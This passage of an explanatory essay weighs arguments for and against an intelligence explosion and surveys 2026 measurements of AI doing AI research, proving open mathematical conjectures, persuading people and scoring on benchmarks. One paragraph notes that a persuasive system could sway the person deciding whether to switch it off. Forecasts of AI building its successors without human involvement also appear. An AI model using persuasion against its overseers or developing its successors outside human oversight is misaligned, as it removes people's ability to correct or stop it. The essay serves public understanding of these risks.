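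Bottlenecks limit growth at any scale. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and leave the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad thinks AI research has many parts that are hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. He does not expect anyone to make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. Advocates of an intelligence explosion can reply that better software needs no new factories, though researchers still need computers to test it.

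Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between producing a computer and producing "nothing of importance". Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of the subject, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that Turing had plenty of cleverer contemporaries who could not have designed a computer nearly as well as he did. Intelligence is therefore different from the ability to design intelligent machines, which is a problem for any argument that treats them as the same.

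His objections are much stronger against enormous gains than against moderate ones. He accepts that harder ideas may not be a great obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know. Machines much less capable than the ones he is arguing against could still leave people behind.

### When feedback outruns harder ideas

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from data on past progress that if AI automates AI research, each improvement could speed up later ones enough to overcome diminishing returns. A simplified example shows how this feedback and diminishing returns could occur together.

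Suppose that machines do all the research at a rate of one unit a year, and that one unit has been done so far. Doubling the total takes them a year. If each doubling makes them three times as fast, they do the two units needed for the next doubling in eight months, and the four needed for the one after that in a little over five. If each doubling makes them only one and a half times as fast, those two doublings take sixteen and twenty-one months. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if the machines' speed more than doubles each time.

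Thorstad could therefore be right that ideas get harder to find and still be wrong that growth will slow. Whether it slows depends on how much a given amount of AI research speeds up the research that follows. The drug and crop figures don't settle that question, because better drugs do not make pharmacologists work faster.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" for all of these outcomes. His definition covers work that people still mostly do themselves, AI that speeds up progress only somewhat, and gains that soon stall. Recursive self-improvement in this sense has clearly begun, but we can't infer from that which outcome to expect.

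### Measuring AI research done by AI

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, which may have been generous. But a steady bias would inflate both figures and could not easily produce such a large rise.

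Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks helps to explain how both results can be true. If the index is roughly a share of working time, and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The calculation leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people lead, which would raise the figure, and the time people spend checking what Claude does, which would lower it.

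The share of code that an AI writes is an even weaker measure of speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software in May, but researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean.

On 6 September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A system that needs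 this much help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but it is far from designing its successor alone.

These figures come from companies that sell the systems they are rating. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide a small outside check. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but if they are typical, judgement about research could become the bottleneck as programming gets faster.

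### Those who fear an explosion and those who doubt it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its rivals.

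In May, his colleague Jack Clark had put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (The Decoder, 2026). *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, 2026) describes a more guarded paper by more than twenty researchers, in which some tentative extrapolations have AI carrying out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

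Clark's event could happen without an explosion. If an AI built a slightly better successor, and that successor built one with only half as large an improvement, this would meet his description and fit the first row of the table. Extrapolations of the length of project AI can handle also leave open whether an explosion would follow, because they measure what the systems can do and not how much each generation speeds up the next.

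Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026). His objection applies to one kind of machine. If he is right, researchers will need a different design, which language models might still help them find. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026) reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, disputed in September that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached artificial general intelligence. He may well be right, but as Chalmers showed, the argument requires only an ability that improves itself, such as programming.

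The technology writer Ramez Naam addresses the feedback itself in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, whereas they should show improvement if AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal. His evidence challenges Amodei more than a dispute about definitions does, but it comes from one company and covers a short period. A series with r at 1.1 would also look unremarkable for its first few generations.

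Chalmers thought a decision not to cause an explosion was the most likely thing to prevent one. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first. The users of Butler's steam engines faced the same pressure from competitors, and Amodei's proposals for coordination are an attempt to reduce that pressure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026). ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

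## What AI systems do better than people, and what they do not

Nobody has yet built the machines that an intelligence explosion would require, but researchers can compare today's AI systems with people. The result depends on which people they choose. A system may do better than an average person, an expert, the best expert in the field, or many experts who have worked together for years. Samuel's checkers program, for example, could beat Samuel but not the contenders for the world title.

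### Problems that mathematicians had not solved

The best evidence from 2026 comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Most of this checking uses Lean, a programming language in which each step of an argument must follow mechanically from earlier ones.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose open conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human guidance, a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

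Astra resolved three others with more attempts and larger budgets. One of them dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest of n such numbers would always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

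Mathematicians had ninety-five years to find this, so the machine's speed explains little. But a collection of open problems favours the machine in one respect, because people have by definition solved none of them. Astra's results show that it can do some things mathematicians had not managed, but not that it is better at mathematics than they are.

The number of solutions grew quickly. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, reports on its project page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October. Many came from OpenAI, which published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October, written by an unreleased model.

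Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or roughly 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate for full solutions would be about 6 per cent rather than 63. Even so, no mathematician has ever solved 234 open problems in a few weeks.

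Other people have verified only part of this. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the results, while *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, puts the figure at about a third. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than a day after publishing them. Fourteen more needed repairs. Leech and colleagues call such errors normal at the frontier of mathematics, and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a gap when he first presented it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he says OpenAI should also publish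 the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

Some of OpenAI's largest claims need more caution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids does not match its written paper, though Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI also says it has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, but it has shown the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, and the claim can't be treated as an established result until others can read it.

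The most important result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November. Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line, which would mean that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which works on Lean's mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof the day after its release.

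It is less clear whether the machines are finding new ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. He thought people had lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together. This resembles Swanson's discovery about fish oil, on a far larger scale. But the November proof looked completely different to him at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). No one yet fully understands that proof, so mathematicians will need time to find out whether he is right.

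Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, disagrees. She compares the proof to inventing a helicopter that can reach the top of Everest, a great achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Her comparison works if the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand something, but not for the many people who just need to know whether the hypothesis is true, because many published theorems depend on it.

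### Persuasion, puzzles and research

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Debaters train to impress judges, which may be a slightly different skill, but a canvasser's job is to ask strangers for money.

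Persuasion is a kind of performance, since a persuasive speaker can be wrong. But it affects control more than most kinds of performance do, because the person who decides whether to switch a system off may also be talking to it.

ARC-AGI-3, which most people find easier than research mathematics, puts the player in an unfamiliar interactive puzzle without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules by acting. People have solved all of its puzzles, though one person might not be able to solve them all. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the organisers use to compare models. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Astra therefore seems more efficient than a typical player at most of what it solves, but on this version of the test it still solves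 less than people have between them.

AI systems have also fallen short of people at research when the task goes beyond a stated conjecture. The First Proof project gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved but never published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten received at least one passing grade from expert referees. Scientific American described the systems as useful but deeply flawed assistants. The mathematicians who supplied the problems had each solved only their own, and no one asked them to try the others.

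Kirgis and colleagues' judges rejected two research results produced by AI agents that used Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The agents were being compared with specialists who had chosen their own questions and had as long as they needed to answer them.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An employee who failed half of their two-day tasks would be considered unreliable. But the model may well be capable of more than this figure shows, because METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably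 measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

| Task | Human comparison | Result | Date (2026) | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 open Erdős conjectures | Mathematicians collectively, who had solved none | Astra: 2 on a fixed budget, 5 with extra attempts | September | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| About 4,000 open problems | Mathematicians collectively | 63% of 372 fully solved, as claimed; 42% of results with Lean proofs | October | OpenAI; others have checked part |
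| Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians collectively since 1859 | Proved by Alpöge working with Claude | November | Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative |
| Persuasion | Debate champions and professional canvassers | AI ahead of both; nearly 3 times the canvassers' effectiveness | June | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzles | People collectively, who have solved all of them | Astra: 62.7% with standard software | September | ARC Prize |
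| Ten unpublished research problems | The mathematician who had solved each one | 7 with at least one passing grade | Second round | First Proof's referees |
| Two open-ended research questions | Authors of unpublished papers | Both results rejected | July | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Long tasks, mostly in software | Skilled people, timed | Half of tasks of at least 16 hours | May | METR |

### What a high score can hide

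FrontierMath Tier 4, another of Epoch AI's tests, has the highest score but the weakest human comparison. It consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent. No group of mathematicians has taken the test under the same conditions, so it is hard to say which people Astra outperformed. An expert in one branch of mathematics would probably fail most of the problems from other branches, while a large department might do very well given a few months.

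A model can also score well because its developers had the problems in advance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had learned those answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. But it solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. On the easier tiers it did better on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 52 per cent of them against 42 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results give no sign of cheating, though they cannot rule it out for later models.

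The problem may be worse in computer security, where tests often use old flaws that people have described online. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the company blog noze, says that the model's score on one such test fell from 100 to 39 per cent after the test's designers rebuilt it without historical vulnerabilities, though the new flaws may simply have been harder to exploit. Open conjectures avoid this problem because they have no known solution to memorise.

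Some test problems contain errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's original 50 problems and removed another 7. When an answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer, and a model with full marks probably had access to the key. Older scores are therefore hard to compare with new ones.

Brute search can make a system look more intelligent than it is, particularly when a computer can discard the failed attempts, but repeating the same search eventually stops helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which the share of problems solved at least once seemed to level off below 50 per cent. Counting every run of every available model raised the share to 57 per cent. Later models passed these figures because they had improved, and more attempts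 with GPT-5 would probably not have reached the same results.

The Erdős results also suggest that Astra does not find its proofs by luck. It disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, once for only 47 dollars, and used three distinct arguments. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the others and solved none. If it were relying on luck, its successes would be scattered more evenly. The Riemann hypothesis shows even more clearly that a proof needs an argument, however long a machine searches. As Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, mathematicians had already used computers to confirm that trillions of zeros lie on the line the hypothesis predicts, but this proved nothing about the infinitely many others.

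Finally, part of a model's score may come from the software around it. ARC Prize also ran Astra with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Its score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost. The standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, is fairer for comparing different companies' models. But the software that preserves reasoning is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person solving a puzzle remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Users also don't much care which component produced a result, since they use them all together.

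Extra software does not always help AI models. Epoch AI gave its models a snapshot of 476,000 mathematics papers and let them delegate work to subordinate agents. An earlier study tried both on a different set of conjectures and found that neither affected the results.

### Whether the user still adds anything

Even when a system is better than its user at some task, the two together might be better than the system alone. For several years chess seemed to show this. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to grandmasters with computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a computer mattered more than the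 strength of the player or the computer.

Human help remained useful to chess programs for perhaps ten or fifteen years after a machine beat the world champion, but its benefit then became very hard to detect. As the programs improved, there were fewer positions in which a person could usefully overrule them. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to consult programs, and at the highest level nearly all their games are now drawn.

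*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found a similar pattern in other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The loss was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in making decisions, and the combinations did better at creating things such as text and images. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026, so the average is now mainly of historical interest.

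A user who overrules an accurate program can make the results worse. Suppose a program answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its user overrules ten of its answers at random. On average, the user spoils nine right answers and corrects one wrong one, which leaves 82 correct. The user breaks even only if half of the overruled answers are wrong, although just a tenth of all the answers are. As the program improves, the user has to know more exactly where it fails, and a user whose own skill has declined is less likely to know.

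*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reports a large later trial in which 1,298 people in Britain were given descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out details that mattered or did not take up a correct suggestion. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but we cannot judge how well people will do with a system from how well it scores on its own.

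Alpöge's work with Claude went much better. By his account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award him the million dollars it offers for a proof.

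He seems to have contributed the direction, and an expert's choice may have saved Claude much fruitless work. No one has tested whether Claude would have found the proof without him. OpenAI says that it produced nearly all of its October manuscripts by giving one prompt to one agent, which would leave the user little to do. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

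Most mathematicians still seem to treat AI as an assistant. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August, up from 4 per cent in April, but only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. (Authors may of course be reluctant to say so.)

Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures only the ability to solve problems, whereas much of research consists of finding the right question. Chess players had no such advantage, because the aim of the game is fixed. But finding questions may not remain a human speciality. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generated some of its October questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. The company did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

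Machines are also taking over the checking of proofs. In early September Anthropic's agents took eleven days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and by November the company said it could do the same in thirty hours. The start-up Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which was so long that no one had fully understood it, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

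Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but it does not check whether that statement is the one people meant to prove. Someone who understands the original question has to check that, or nobody will know what the machine has proved. Bloom therefore read every problem statement that software had written for the Erdős test, and the checkers of the Riemann proof compared its theorem with the version in Lean's library. Reading a short statement is much less work than reading 17 million lines.
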